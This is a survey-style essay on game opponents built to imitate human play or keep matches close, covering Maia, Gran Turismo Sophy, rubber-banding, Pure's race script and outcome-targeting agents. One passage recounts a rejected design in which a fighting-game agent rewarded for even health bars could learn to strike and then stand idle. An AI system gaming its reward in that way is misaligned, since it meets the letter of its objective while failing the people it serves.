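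Maia does no search. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that search, which is crucial to AlphaZero's strength, tends to make predictions of human moves worse. Each Maia model was most accurate for players rated near those it had trained on. The lowest accuracy was 46 percent, when the model for 1900-rated players predicted the moves of players rated 1100. No tested version of Stockfish or Leela, another strong chess program, did better than that at any rating.

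A program that always plays the most likely human move will still be too strong. Suppose that 40 percent of players at some rating find the right move, while the remaining 60 percent divide equally among four mistakes. The right move is then the most likely one, so the program plays it every time. To blunder as often as those players do, the program has to draw moves at random in the predicted proportions, so that its random mistakes are ones people make.

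Separate models can also be inconsistent, with a move becoming more likely at one rating and less likely at the next. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced them with a single model that takes both players' ratings as input. Monroe and colleagues present its successor, Maia-3, which blends two learned descriptions, one of a player rated 0 and one of a player rated 5,000. For a player rated 1,500, it uses 70 percent of the first and 30 percent of the second.

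On 884,049 positions from fast games on Lichess, the original Maia matched 51.6 percent of human moves, using whichever of its models was closest to the player's rating. Maia-2 matched 52.0 percent. Allie, a larger model that processes a game as a sequence of moves, as a language model processes text, matched 55.9 percent with search. Maia-3 matched 57.1 percent without search and with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters.

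No model could score 100 percent on this test, because two people with the same rating often play different moves in the same position. The test also leaves out the first ten moves and all moves after a player drops below 30 seconds, when people make some of their wildest mistakes. It measures how well a model predicts people's moves, which is only indirect evidence of whether they enjoy playing against it.

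Other researchers have modelled individual players instead of players at a given rating. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes the aim as learning "a flawed, human value function" from players who are not experts. The method starts from a set of prototype players and adapts to a new person after a small number of games. Someone could use such a model to practise against a copy of a particular rival.

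Chen and colleagues kept the search in their Go program. They trained a network on 495,000 human games to give each move a strength score, so that moves by higher-ranked players score higher on average. They added randomly altered moves as an artificial lowest rank, because the network might otherwise give unpredictable scores to moves that people rarely play. The search disfavors moves whose scores are far from that of the rank it is imitating, including moves that are too strong. Wu and colleagues' earlier program ran the same search at every level and changed only how it chose the final move. Chen and colleagues' program matched 51.33 percent of human moves, compared with 42.56 percent for the best earlier method.

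The same sort of model can estimate how strong a human player is. In *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games*, Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of a player's moves would be for people at various ranks, and combined these estimates with Chen and colleagues' strength scores. Their method placed Go players in the correct one of 11 rank groups 80 percent of the time using 10 games, and 92 percent of the time using 20. With a single game, it found the exact group only 38 percent of the time but came within one group 83 percent of the time, which is probably close enough to choose a first opponent.

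A model imitating a weak chess player can register a threat to a piece and still let the piece be taken. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting and finds the best move at a high one. They trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96 percent accurate whichever rating the model was imitating.

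The team next retrained only the model's last layer, which turns this internal activity into a choice of move. This raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. Some of the gain came from training on the right answers, and a layer trained for one concept lost much of its advantage on others. But the last layer could only use information already present in the model's internal activity. Mick West deliberately built something similar into his weak poker players, which calculated the right play and then departed from it, whereas Maia-2 developed this behavior by learning to predict the moves of people who may never have seen the threat.

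Imitation needs a large archive of human games. Chess and Go servers have millions, but a new strategy game has none at launch, and later rule changes can make old games misleading.

### What counts as a fair match?

In fast games, learned agents again raise the problem of superhuman perception and control. AlphaStar, from Google DeepMind, learned to play *StarCraft II*, in which each player commands dozens of units at once. In matches DeepMind showed in January 2019, it beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute than they did.

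Critics answered that the average was the wrong measure. Many of a professional's clicks are useless, while nearly all of AlphaStar's actions had an effect, and in decisive fights it acted in short bursts faster and more precisely than any human could. It could also see everything visible on the map at once, whereas a person has to move a camera. A version that had to use a camera lost a live game to Komincz.

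DeepMind tightened the limits later that year. AlphaStar now played through a camera-like view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, but it still ranked above 99.8 percent of active players on the game's public servers. The cap allowed it to take all 22 actions within one second, and none of the limits made its clicks less precise.

Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, treat fairness between AI and people as a problem for game benchmarks in general. Besides how they see the game and act in it, the two sides can be unequal in how much they have practiced, how much computing power they have, and what they know beforehand. AlphaStar's agents, for example, each trained on up to 200 years of play. People have an advantage in general knowledge, since they know what a wall or a bridge is before they start the game.

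A researcher testing whether a program has good strategic judgement has to account for all of these advantages. Someone playing at home probably won't care how long the opponent trained, but will notice an army that dodges every shot. Studios can therefore concentrate on limiting what the opponent perceives and how it acts, as shooter programmers have done with sight cones and reaction timers.

### From champion to product

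Gran Turismo Sophy is one of the few superhuman agents that customers can play against in a commercial game. Sony AI and the studio Polyphony Digital built it for the *Gran Turismo* racing simulations. It learned by trial and error, earning reward for progress around the track and for overtaking. In July 2021, it lost a team event against four of the world's best *Gran Turismo* drivers by 86 points to 70. In October, after more training, it won the rematch by 104 to 52.

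Sophy needed more than speed to be an acceptable opponent. Racing drivers are expected to leave each other room, and judges penalise those who cause crashes, but a program rewarded only for progress has no reason to avoid bumping another car when that helps it. The developers therefore subtracted reward for collisions, with separate penalties for hitting a car from behind and for contact that a judge might call unsporting. They had to set these penalties carefully, because an agent penalised too heavily for contact will give way whenever a rival comes near. Sophy's objective was still unbounded. It tried to get around the track as fast as it could and pass everyone, but the penalties for some ways of doing so now outweighed the rewards.

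The public could first race against Sophy in a *Gran Turismo 7* mode called Race Together, about a year after the research appeared. Sony AI's *From Research to Deployment in One Year* explains that the network had to fit on a PlayStation 5 and make decisions in real time. The developers play-tested many ways of presenting the agent before they settled on one for beginners, intermediate drivers and top racers. Players raced against four Sophy opponents in cars of differing performance, so at least part of the handicap came from the cars rather than from Sophy's driving. A separate one-on-one race in identical cars let players find out how good Sophy was.

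Sophy 2.0, the full release, came out on November 1, 2023, only on the PlayStation 5 (Sony AI, 2023). Version 2.1 followed on March 27, 2025, and added the agent to Custom Race, a mode in which players set up their own events (Sony AI, 2025). A later update added it to another circuit (PlayStation Blog, *Gran Turismo 7 Update 1.61 available today*).

By then some players preferred Sophy to the game's ordinary opponents. In the fan forum thread *GT7 June 2026 Update Discussion*, one wrote that racing the regular AI had become impossible after Sophy. This player liked to recreate endurance races, in which fast and slow classes of car share the track. The regular AI's fastest cars got stuck behind the slower ones, while Sophy could find a way through traffic.

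## How do racing games keep the field close?

Players of a racing game usually want other cars near them. If the computer drivers keep a fixed pace, most players will be faster or slower, and the gap will grow every lap until they are driving alone. A more skilled computer driver doesn't solve this, since one like Gran Turismo Sophy would leave most people behind in an equal car. Many racing games therefore use *rubber-banding*, which speeds up opponents who are behind the player and slows those ahead, as if elastic joined the cars. *Affective Game Computing* (2023), a survey, counts it among the industry's most popular kinds of *dynamic difficulty adjustment*, changing a game's difficulty during play in response to how the player is doing.

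A studio can keep the field close openly or in secret. Most racing games try to hide it, according to a game design book in O'Reilly's online library. In *Burnout*, *Need for Speed* and many others, a hidden system called rubber banding controls how fast the rivals drive.

### What the basic rule does to a race

Suppose that a computer-driven car has a base speed of 50 metres per second, and the program raises this by 0.2 percent for every metre the car trails the player. If the player's lead is $d$ metres, the car's speed in metres per second is

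$$v = 50 \times (1 + 0.002\,d)$$

A player who drives at a steady 51 m/s pulls away at first, but the computer's car speeds up as the lead grows. It reaches 50.5 m/s when the lead is 5 metres and 51 m/s when the lead is 10 metres, so the lead stays at 10 metres for the rest of the race. If the computer's car had stayed at 50 m/s, the player would be 180 metres ahead after three minutes.

If the player falls behind, $d$ is negative and the same formula slows the car down.

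| Player's speed | Result after three minutes without the rule | Result with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 49 m/s | 180 metres behind | 10 metres behind |
| 51 m/s | 180 metres ahead | 10 metres ahead |
| 52 m/s | 360 metres ahead | 20 metres ahead |
| 55 m/s | 900 metres ahead | 50 metres ahead |

The faster driver still wins, but by very little: at 51 m/s, a 10-metre lead is about a fifth of a second. The rule divides the player's margin by 18 in a three-minute race and by 36 in a six-minute one, so a player who drives well keeps a smaller share of their lead in a longer race.

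Driving well early in the race also has almost no effect on the result. Each extra metre of lead makes the pursuing car 0.1 m/s faster, so roughly a tenth of any remaining gain or loss disappears every second. Suppose the 51 m/s player slides wide and loses 20 metres. If this happens a minute before the finish, it shortens the player's lead at the line by about 5 centimetres. If it happens five seconds before the finish, it shortens the lead by about 12 metres, and the player, who was 10 metres ahead, loses the race.

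A player who understands this can drive more slowly until near the end. Someone who drives at 49 m/s for the first 170 seconds will be only 10 metres behind, and can then win by two to three metres by driving at 51 m/s for ten seconds. Without the rule, the same driver would lose by 160 metres.

Under this formula, a player who holds back gains nothing directly but loses almost nothing either, so they can save anything in short supply for the end of the race. For example, a single-use boost that adds 5 m/s for ten seconds gains the player 32 metres if used in the last ten seconds, but only 8 centimetres if it runs out a minute before the finish.

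Players do exploit rubber-banding, and *Human-Computer Interaction with Adaptable & Adaptive Motion-based Games for Health* (2020) lists this as a known weakness of the technique. In an experiment reported in *The Trick is to Stay Behind?* (Gonçalves, Barros and colleagues, 2024), pairs of friends raced each other in a game that sometimes slowed whoever was ahead. One participant realised that the game would not slow him if he stayed behind, so he held back a little on purpose, and won.

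### How *Pure* replaced the rule

Black Rock, a Disney-owned studio, used rubber-banding in its earlier *ATV* games and had to give the computer riders extra abilities to make it work. Critics did not object much, but the team did. At a developers' conference, lead gameplay programmer Iain Gilfeather called the technique "not fair" and "not fun" (GamesIndustry.biz, *Rubber banding is "not fair and not fun"*). He argued that players want to feel that everyone races by the same rules, and that if they see opponents adjusting to them, "they'll feel like they're only along for the ride".

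The studio's next game was *Pure* (2008), an off-road racing game in which riders perform tricks as they fly off jumps. Eduardo Jimenez, who worked on its AI, described what replaced rubber-banding in an article for other developers. He complained that under rubber-banding, players can easily spot a rider going superhumanly fast or absurdly slowly, and that the first three quarters of the race hardly matter, while one mistake near the end can lose it. Both problems follow from the arithmetic above.

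The team first gave each computer rider a set of skills, expressed as numbers from 0 to 1, such as how well the rider performed tricks and how often the tricks failed. A rider could lose time by botching a landing, which looks more natural than a sudden loss of speed. For normal difficulty, the team tried skills between 0.4 and 0.6 and kept them fixed for the whole race. This was fair, but the riders' skill almost never matched the player's, so the player spent most of the race alone.

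So the team raised or lowered the skills during the race by an amount that depended on how the race was going. They called this dynamic competition balancing. Jimenez admits that the first version could be called a rubber band with some variations, and that the team chose another name because "rubber banding" had such a bad reputation.

In that version, each rider aimed for a place in the standings, with first place reserved for the human, but riders finished in a random order and the human was still often alone. The rider in second may be 5 metres behind the leader or 500, so a place in the standings doesn't determine how close the riders are. Sorting the riders into groups, each with a leader, made the system more complicated without keeping the groups together.

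The skills themselves were part of the problem. If a rider lands every trick with a skill above 0.5 and fails every trick below it, raising the skill from 0.3 to 0.4 changes nothing. Most adjustments were smaller than 0.2, so the team needed skills that changed a rider's performance smoothly and evenly over a wide range.

The team solved this with what they called a race script, which described how the designers wanted a race to unfold for players of different ability. A player about as good as the best computer riders was meant to move up the field for the first 70 to 80 percent of the race and then fight for first place. The programmers turned the script into a target distance for each computer rider, in metres ahead of or behind the player, and changed these targets as the race went on.

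| Group | Riders | Target at the start | Target near the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced | 4 | 500 metres ahead of the player | Level with the player |
| Middle | 4 | 250 metres ahead | 250 metres behind |
| Back | 4 | Level with the player | 500 metres behind |
| Close | 3 | Level with the player | Level with the player |

A rider's skills rise or fall in proportion to its distance from its target position, with the largest change at about 150 metres or more. For example, an advanced rider with skills of 0.5 might be 400 metres ahead of the player early in the race, when its target is 500 metres ahead. Because the rider is 100 metres short, it gets two thirds of the largest increase. If the difficulty level allows changes of up to 0.15, its skills rise to 0.6. Simple rubber-banding would instead slow this rider down because it is already far ahead of the player.

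The player sees the leaders pull out of sight, the middle group slowly come back within reach, and the leaders reappear in time for the finish. The three riders in the close group are there so that the player doesn't ride alone between groups. They also seem to be working their way up the field.

Several smaller rules support the script. All the computer riders get top skills for the first 10 to 20 seconds, so that they pass the player and form their groups. Some testers found the early laps too easy, so the team added a small bonus to the riders' skills that shrinks every lap and is gone by the last. The targets stop moving when 80 percent of the race is over, which leaves the player among the leaders for the final stretch. During that stretch, the limit on how much the riders' skills can increase falls to zero, but their skills can still decrease. This makes a player much less likely to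 lose the race because of a mistake near the end.

The limits on skill matter most for fairness. Suppose they let the best riders average between 48 and 52 m/s. A player who averages 53 will pull away and one who averages 47 will fall behind, just as they would without any balancing. But players who average 49 and 51 will both reach the last part of the race with the leaders close by. The early part of a race in *Pure* therefore counts for little unless the player drives very well or very badly.

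In theory, holding back should also still work. The leaders would wait, within their limits, for a player who dawdled through the first 80 percent of the race, and after that they would be less and less able to raise their skills in response to a sprint. *Pure*'s main protection was that players didn't know the script. Gilfeather wanted "no easily spotted race management", and Jimenez hoped that players had never noticed the system. Jimenez credits focus tests with exposing the AI's faults during development, but gives no figures on how players judged the finished races.

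Mi and Gao (2022) argued that the usual rubber-band systems adapt poorly, and built one whose adjustments follow a more flexible curve. They tested it with different numbers of players, game modes and track lengths, and reported that it adapted better and gave players a better experience.

### A game that needs the player to fall behind

In 2010 Black Rock released *Split/Second*, in which drivers set off huge explosions around the track to wreck their rivals. These "power plays" can bring down a building, make a helicopter drop explosives or change the route. A reviewer for the website Thunderbolt complained that the AI was unfair, saying that opponents drifted impossibly well, returned from wrecks instantly and often closed a six-second gap within two seconds.

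That last claim is probably an exaggeration. At 50 m/s a six-second gap is 300 metres, and a car would have to travel at 200 m/s, or 720 kilometres an hour, to close it in two seconds. But the reviewer also often dropped from first place to fifth while driving well in a faster car, and Gilfeather had said this would make players feel that their driving had little effect on the result.

Dave Mark, a game AI developer, read the review and defended the design. A driver can use a power play only on cars in front, so the leader can't use the game's main attraction. Mark argued that rubber-banding keeps the leader under pressure in most racing games, but that in *Split/Second* it is meant to stop the player from staying in first place for long. He rejected the idea of letting leaders attack the cars behind them because, although it would work as a tactic, the leader would miss the spectacle.

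Mark inferred this purpose from how the game plays and doesn't quote anyone at Black Rock. His argument is a good reason to keep some rivals ahead of the player, but it doesn't justify letting them get out of reach. The reviewer accepted that power plays explained the close pack and found it fairly easy to wreck opponents with them, but complained that the computer cars sometimes pulled too far ahead. A target like those in *Pure*, set a short distance in front of the player, would have given the player something to blow up without requiring impossible driving.

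### *Mario Kart*'s items

In Nintendo's *Mario Kart* games, drivers get a random item when they hit a box on the track, and the odds depend on their place in the race. The leader tends to get something modest. A driver near the back may get a Bullet Bill, which steers the kart automatically at high speed for a few seconds and can carry it to the middle of the pack. The blue shell, which the game never gives to the leader, races to the front and knocks over whoever is in first place.

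These items help whoever is behind, as rubber-banding does, but players object to them less. Soren Johnson argues in *Our Cheatin’ Hearts* (Game Developer, 2009) that this is because the rule is explicit and applies to everyone. A player hit by a computer driver's blue shell knows that they may get the same item if they fall behind. Johnson compares it to the board game *Settlers of Catan*, in which players can use a robber to block the leader's tiles and nobody considers it cheating.

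The items may appeal to players partly because players have to do something to benefit from them. Someone who picks up a shell still has to aim it or choose a good moment to use it, whereas a driver whose rivals quietly slow down has done nothing to catch up. The Bullet Bill is an exception because it drives for the player.

*Mario Kart* isn't a clean test of Johnson's explanation, because the series has also used ordinary rubber-banding on its computer drivers, which players may resent even if they accept the items. Mark described this rubber-banding in *Mario Kart: Double Dash*, where a leader who makes a mistake can expect someone to pass.

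Some people also reject the items. One participant told Gonçalves and colleagues that he doesn't consider *Mario Kart* competitive, because it rewards drivers for being behind. Another was happy with catch-up rules in a racing game among friends but thought people would be upset to find them in a serious competitive shooter.

### Balancing races between people

When both drivers are people, a studio can't adjust the opponent without interfering with someone's game. Cechanowicz and colleagues (2014), in *Improving player balancing in racing games*, tested whether players would accept this. They built a racing game, matched experts with novices, and compared several techniques that helped the weaker driver and held back the stronger one by adjusting factors such as speed, acceleration and steering. The techniques made races significantly closer. Novices felt more competitive, and both groups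 preferred racing with balancing. Helping novices in more than one way worked better than helping with a single skill.

The experts' reaction is surprising, since they lost their advantage. But neither group's enjoyment ratings changed, so this is better evidence that balancing does no harm than that it makes racing more fun.

Gonçalves and colleagues studied which kinds of balancing players resent. Eight pairs of friends raced penguins down icy tracks on a split screen. Each player had a separate track that mirrored the other's. After a race without any balancing, the pairs tried seven catch-up devices, one per race. The game marked each device with visible effects. The players then rated each device, with higher numbers being better.

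| Device | Enjoyment | Effectiveness | Fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer obstacles for the trailing player | 4.19 | 4.13 | 4.06 |
| More obstacles for the leader | 3.88 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Speed boost with a protective shield | 4.19 | 4.25 | 3.69 |
| Wall with a narrow tunnel in front of the leader | 3.56 | 3.81 | 3.44 |
| Speed boost without a shield | 2.69 | 2.63 | 3.13 |
| Gate that stops the leader until a light turns green | 3.50 | 3.94 | 3.00 |
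| Forced braking of the leader | 2.88 | 3.75 | 2.56 |

Forced braking produced the closest finishes, with an average gap of 2.0 seconds, compared with 5.2 seconds over all the races, but players rated it the least fair. A studio that judged its balancing only by how close the finishes were would still have picked it.

In the interviews, players distinguished between making the race harder and taking control away. They could dodge extra obstacles if they drove well enough, but they could do nothing about the brake. Similarly, most disliked the unshielded boost because the game triggered it whether they wanted it or not, and the extra speed could send them into a tree. The shielded boost took almost no skill, but players enjoyed it, partly because it gave them a chance to catch up without guaranteeing that they would get ahead.

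The study had only 16 participants, nearly all young men who played games regularly, and the researchers did not test the differences for statistical significance. The gap between the brake and the obstacles is large and fits what participants said in the interviews, but the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The high ratings for changing the obstacles fit an earlier proposal, *Circuit-Adaptive Challenge Balancing in Racing Games* (2014), to alter the track during a race so that each player gets a suitable challenge. Players told Gonçalves and colleagues that added and removed obstacles felt like part of the game, but said the gate was too blatant an attempt to even things up.

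Two players also said that help becomes less acceptable in the last moments of a race. *Pure* makes its computer riders easiest to beat at that point, but this puts only the computer riders at a disadvantage, not other people.

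## Can an opponent aim for a close result instead of a win?

The computer riders in *Pure* aimed for a distance from the player, not for first place. A program can do something similar in a board game or a fight if it can predict where each of its moves will lead. An *outcome-targeting agent* picks its actions to bring about a chosen result, such as a near draw, instead of a win. A handicap, by contrast, weakens an opponent by a set amount, so the result depends on who is playing. An outcome-targeting agent should in principle give a beginner and a champion equally close games without knowing beforehand which one it faces.

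The simplest such agent predicts a result $r_i$ for each possible move and plays the move with the smallest $|r_i - t|$, where $t$ is the target. Suppose the results are chances of winning and the target is 0.50. If the available moves give chances of 0.58, 0.49 and 0.20, the agent plays the second one.

Now suppose the human has made some mistakes, and the agent's moves lead to winning chances of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30. These are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.20 away from the target of 0.50, so the agent plays the last one. The human sees an opponent that was winning easily blunder and fall behind in one move. On the next turn the agent plays as well as it can to get back to 0.50, which makes the blunder look even more deliberate.

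The agent also needs a strong player's judgement to lose on purpose. If it cannot see a trap five moves deep, it will mistake a lost position for a level one and play into that position. Most programs also predict results by assuming good play from both sides. A position that is level between two masters may be an easy win against a beginner, so the agent can fail to produce a close game even when its prediction is accurate under that assumption.

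### What happens when a program aims for zero

In *Minibal*, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026) tested the simple rule in seven board games, including chess, draughts and xiangqi (Chinese chess). They scored finished games by margin as well as by winner. In chess, the margin was the difference in value between the two sides' remaining pieces. The agent chose the move with the value closest to zero and assumed that its opponent would try to win. They gave the agent strong neural networks for judging positions and matched it against a program with weak ones, for 800 matches of each game. They also tested an ordinary program that tried to win and an agent that aimed for the smallest win it could find.

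| What the stronger program aimed for | Won | Drawn | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A win | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| The result nearest zero | 1% | 30% | 69% |
| The smallest win, or failing that the smallest loss | 21% | 54% | 24% |

The agent that aimed for zero lost more than two thirds of its games, though almost always narrowly. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave suspect that it too often chose slightly losing positions, from which even a weak opponent could win. The rule rates being slightly behind as highly as being slightly ahead, even though finishing slightly behind is a loss. Aiming for a tiny win leaves some room for error before the agent loses.

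This better agent will still pass up a certain win for a position that it rates slightly better than level, and it may then lose because the rating was wrong. A person who saw it pass over a checkmate in one move would conclude that it wasn't trying. When the researchers made it take every win it had proved, its win rate went from 3 percentage points below its loss rate to about 10 points above it. They suggest applying this rule only to wins within a few moves, since people won't notice when the program misses a deeper one.

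The smallest-win agent won too often against a much weaker program that judged positions only by random simulations. Its wins exceeded its losses by 38 points when it had 20 seconds per move. Less time per move evened the results, but with too little time the agent lost more often than it won. Keeping a game close against a weak player therefore takes a certain amount of calculation. All the opponents were programs, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would enjoy these games or notice anything strange about them.

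### Losing without looking foolish

A studio might instead train an agent by trial and error and reward it whenever the fight is even. Andrade, Ramalho and colleagues (2005) write in *Challenge-Sensitive Action Selection* that they decided against this because the agent could learn to hit the player hard and then stand still, without defending itself, until the player had hit it back. The agent would collect its reward because the score stayed balanced, but no player would take it for a real opponent.

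Their solution separated learning to fight as well as possible from choosing how well to fight. They tested it in Knock'Em, a fighting game in the style of *Street Fighter*. For each situation, the agent learned how much each punch, kick, jump or fireball was likely to improve the difference between its life points and the player's. It then ranked the actions from best to worst and used one rank at a time, such as always playing the third-best action.

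Both fighters started with 100 life points, and the agent compared the two totals every 100 cycles of the game loop. If it had fewer points than the player, it shifted towards its best actions. If it was ahead by less than 10, it made no change, and if it was further ahead, it shifted towards weaker ones. The interval had to be long enough for an attack to take effect but short enough to follow changes in how the player was doing. Andrade and colleagues had considered random actions as a simpler way to weaken the agent, but the fighter would then punch the air while its opponent was on the far side of the arena.

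An action's rank doesn't show how much worse it is than the one above it. Wu and colleagues raised the same objection to keeping a fixed number of top moves in Go. For example, if only a block will stop a fireball, the second-best action may be a disaster.

Role-playing games need a different method, because a team of fighters and wizards has to choose among dozens of spells and attacks. In *Adaptive game AI with dynamic scripting*, Spronck, Ponsen and colleagues (2006) gave each type of character a collection of hand-written rules. Before a fight, the program makes a short script for each character by drawing rules at random, with higher-weighted rules more likely to be picked. After the fight, it raises the weights of rules that worked and lowers those of rules that did not, so the team gradually learns to beat whatever tactic it faces.

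They tried three changes to make the team play evenly instead. The first gave the highest reward for a middling performance, so rules that won too easily lost weight. The second put a ceiling on the weights so good rules could not crowd out mediocre ones. The third, *top culling*, let weights rise above the ceiling but kept any rule whose weight did so out of the scripts. The ceiling fell by 10 percent after each win and rose by 10 percent after each loss, so a team that kept winning lost access to its best rules.

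They tested these changes against eight scripted tactics and counted 45 to 55 wins in 100 fights as an even match. Rewarding middling performance failed against six of the eight. The plain ceiling failed only against a tactic so poor that a random selection of rules usually beat it. Top culling produced even matches against all eight. Against a tactic modelled on a novice player, it cut the team's wins from 75 to 50 in 100 fights, and in the commercial game *Neverwinter Nights* from 79 to 50.

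Top culling probably worked best because the program kept learning which options were strongest. Like Andrade's fighter, it set those options aside but could use them again as soon as the player improved. The target win rate could also be something other than half. When the researchers made the ceiling fall by 30 percent after each win, the team won 35 fights in 100 against the novice tactic.

Spronck and colleagues still wanted players to be able to turn the feature off, since some would feel that a forced even match diminished their achievement. Their tests used no human players. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment via Dynamic Scripting* later tested the technique with people in a brawler, a game of constant close fighting. It advises game designers to test longer play sessions and to adjust the difficulty in more than one way.

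### Gentle play in Go

Strong Go players often play weaker ones to teach or entertain them, and children in particular need to win fairly often to stay interested. In *Production of Various Strategies and Position Control for Monte-Carlo Go*, Ikeda and Viennot (2013) cite a master of shogi (Japanese chess) who thought 2 wins and 13 losses was about right for a professional playing children after a competition. The child has to believe that good play won the game. They add that many strong players are not very good at this.

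Ikeda and Viennot wrote rules for a program that aims for a close result. The program first searches and estimates its chance of winning after each possible move. If one move is far better than the others, it plays that move, because anything else would look absurd. If its chance of winning has fallen below a floor, such as 30 percent, it also plays its best move, so that it doesn't lose without a struggle. Between the floor and an upper limit, such as 45 percent, it considers the moves that are nearly as good as the best and plays the most natural-looking one.

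Above the upper limit, the program tries to give away its advantage by picking the worst move that still looks natural enough. The more a move gives away, the more natural it has to look. The program measures how natural a move looks by the probability that strong players would choose it, learned from records of their games. Here is Ikeda and Viennot's example, with the upper limit at 45 percent.

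| Move | Chance of winning | Given away | Probability that a strong player picks it | Minimum required | Allowed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 54% | 0 points | 15% | 5% | Yes |
| B | 51% | 3 points | 25% | 10% | Yes |
| C | 49% | 5 points | 15% | 20% | No |
| D | 48% | 6 points | 25% | 20% | Yes |
| E | 38% | 16 points | 30% | Never allowed | No |

The program plays D. An agent that aimed for the middle of the range from 30 to 45 percent would have played E and given away 16 points at once. In the earlier case, with chances of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, these rules would forbid the last move. The program would stay far ahead for the moment and look for less obvious ways to lose its lead later.

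The program played people on an online Go server at several settings, using a 13 × 13 board. At full strength, it won 92 percent of its games against the weakest group of players. With its thinking time cut to 8 percent of normal, it still won 91 percent. With the gentlest rules, it won only 36 percent.

Ten players then looked through two records of the program playing gently, one with its full rules and one from a version that ignored how natural a move looked. They listed an average of 1.9 unnatural moves in the first and 5.2 in the second, and all ten found fewer in the first. The players knew that the stronger side was holding back and were searching for bad moves, so this test was harder to pass than an ordinary game.

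But the rules did not give everyone a close game. The setting that changed the program's play least won 82 percent of its games against the weakest group but only 29 percent against the strongest, and the setting that was easiest on players lost all 14 of its games against the strongest group. An operator would have to choose a setting based on roughly how good the player was, which the server did not report. Shi, Fan and colleagues, from the same research group, later ran into problems when they applied the method to newer and stronger Go programs.

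### Do people enjoy an even match?

An opponent that uses Monte Carlo tree search can aim for a close result if it scores simulations by how near they end to that result, not by whether they end in a win. Simon Demediuk and colleagues introduced a family of such agents in *Monte Carlo tree search based algorithms for dynamic difficulty adjustment* (2017) and tested three agents on players of a fighting game in *Challenging AI* (2019).

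*The Impact of Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment on Player Experience in Video Games* (Vang, 2021) describes how the three opponents worked. One used a closeness score throughout its search to find ways to keep the two fighters' health equal. Another searched for ways to win, and tried to even up the health bars only when it picked its action. The third used Andrade's method of moving up and down a ranking.

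Thirty-one people fought all of the agents. The agent that searched for a close result won 51 percent of its fights, nearest to the researchers' goal of half, and players rated it the most difficult. The agent that searched for a win and then held back won 46 percent, and players found it the most enjoyable and the most realistic. The ranking agent won 41 percent. Vang takes this to mean that players want a challenge but also want to win more than half the time. That may be right, but the win rates are similar and the agents chose their actions in different ways, so players may have preferred how one of them fought.

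A much larger experiment kept the method the same and changed only the target. Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023, *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*) built a board game in which explorers and owls collect coins from tiles that turn to lava behind them. They randomly assigned 311 people to face an agent that tried to lose by 15 coins, to draw, or to win by 15. Each person played a short tutorial and two full games, and could play again after being told the paid part was over.

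| | Easy | Balanced | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target for the player's margin | +15 | 0 | −15 |
| Median margin | +18 | −1 | −15 |
| Players who won | 100% | 13% | 6% |
| Players who drew | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Players who lost | 0% | 63% | 94% |
| Average enjoyment score | 39.3 | 38.2 | 37.5 |
| Chose to play again | 20% | 29% | 30% |

The agent came very close to its targets, given that margins in this game can in theory run from −81 to 81. But in the balanced group, almost five times as many people lost as won. They mostly lost by a few coins, which barely affects a measure of the margin but matters a great deal to someone who wants to win. The board-game agent that aimed for zero had the same problem, except that there it was the program that lost narrowly. A studio that cares how often its customers win has to aim for that win rate directly.

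Neither enjoyment nor the share of people who played again differed significantly between the groups. This result counts seriously against the common belief that people enjoy a game most when its difficulty matches their skill, because the researchers registered their predictions in advance and controlled the difficulty well. But with about 100 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. Participants also played for only about seven minutes, and the game's novelty may have mattered more to them than the result.

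Cutting and colleagues report that players did not notice the manipulation. They infer this because players in all three groups gave similar ratings of how much control they felt they had. They did not ask players directly whether the opponent was holding back, and every group faced an agent that adjusted itself, so the study had no ordinary opponent for comparison.

They also point out a drawback of accurate targeting. If a player got better between the first game and the second, the agent played better too, and the margin stayed almost the same. Players may enjoy a game largely because they can see themselves improve, but the more precisely an agent hits its target, the less their improvement shows in the result.

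JaeYoung Moon, a PhD student who built adaptive opponents with tree search, told Analytics India Magazine that an even win rate was not enough for everyone, because some people like hard games and others like easy ones. Moon instead designed the agents to target four states of mind, including how challenged and how competent the player felt. A program has to estimate these from the player's actions.

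*Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) describes a system that adjusts difficulty between fights. It has a set of computer fighters trained in different styles, and a language model picks the next one based on the player's record. The model is instructed to choose easier opponents for someone on a losing streak and stronger ones for someone on a winning streak, so that the player usually wins but still finds it challenging. Such a system can let each fighter do its best, because it helps the player through the choice of opponent.

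### Adjusting the rest of the game

Many games have no single rival whose moves could keep the result close, so studios adjust the enemies, supplies and pacing instead. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (2026), a review of training games, describes this kind of dynamic difficulty adjustment as a control loop. The program measures how the player is doing, compares this with a target, and changes a setting to reduce the gap. The systems below aim to keep players from getting stuck or bored, though a publisher could use the same loop to get players to spend more.

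Robin Hunicke and Vernell Chapman built an early research system called Hamlet, which they added to *Half-Life*. It estimated from the damage a player had been taking how likely they were to run out of health soon, and adjusted the game if the danger was too high. Andrade and colleagues write that, under this approach, a struggling player might find more weapons, recover health faster or face fewer opponents. They note that it works only in games where a program can change the surroundings. Where it does work, it avoids a difficulty that chess and Go programs face, because placing a medical kit around the next corner doesn't look like a blunder.

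The horror game *Resident Evil 4* (2005) keeps a hidden difficulty rank that rises when the player fights well and falls when the player gets hurt or dies. The rank affects how aggressive enemies are and how much damage they do. After a death, the game may also remove some enemies from the area, and the player may never know.

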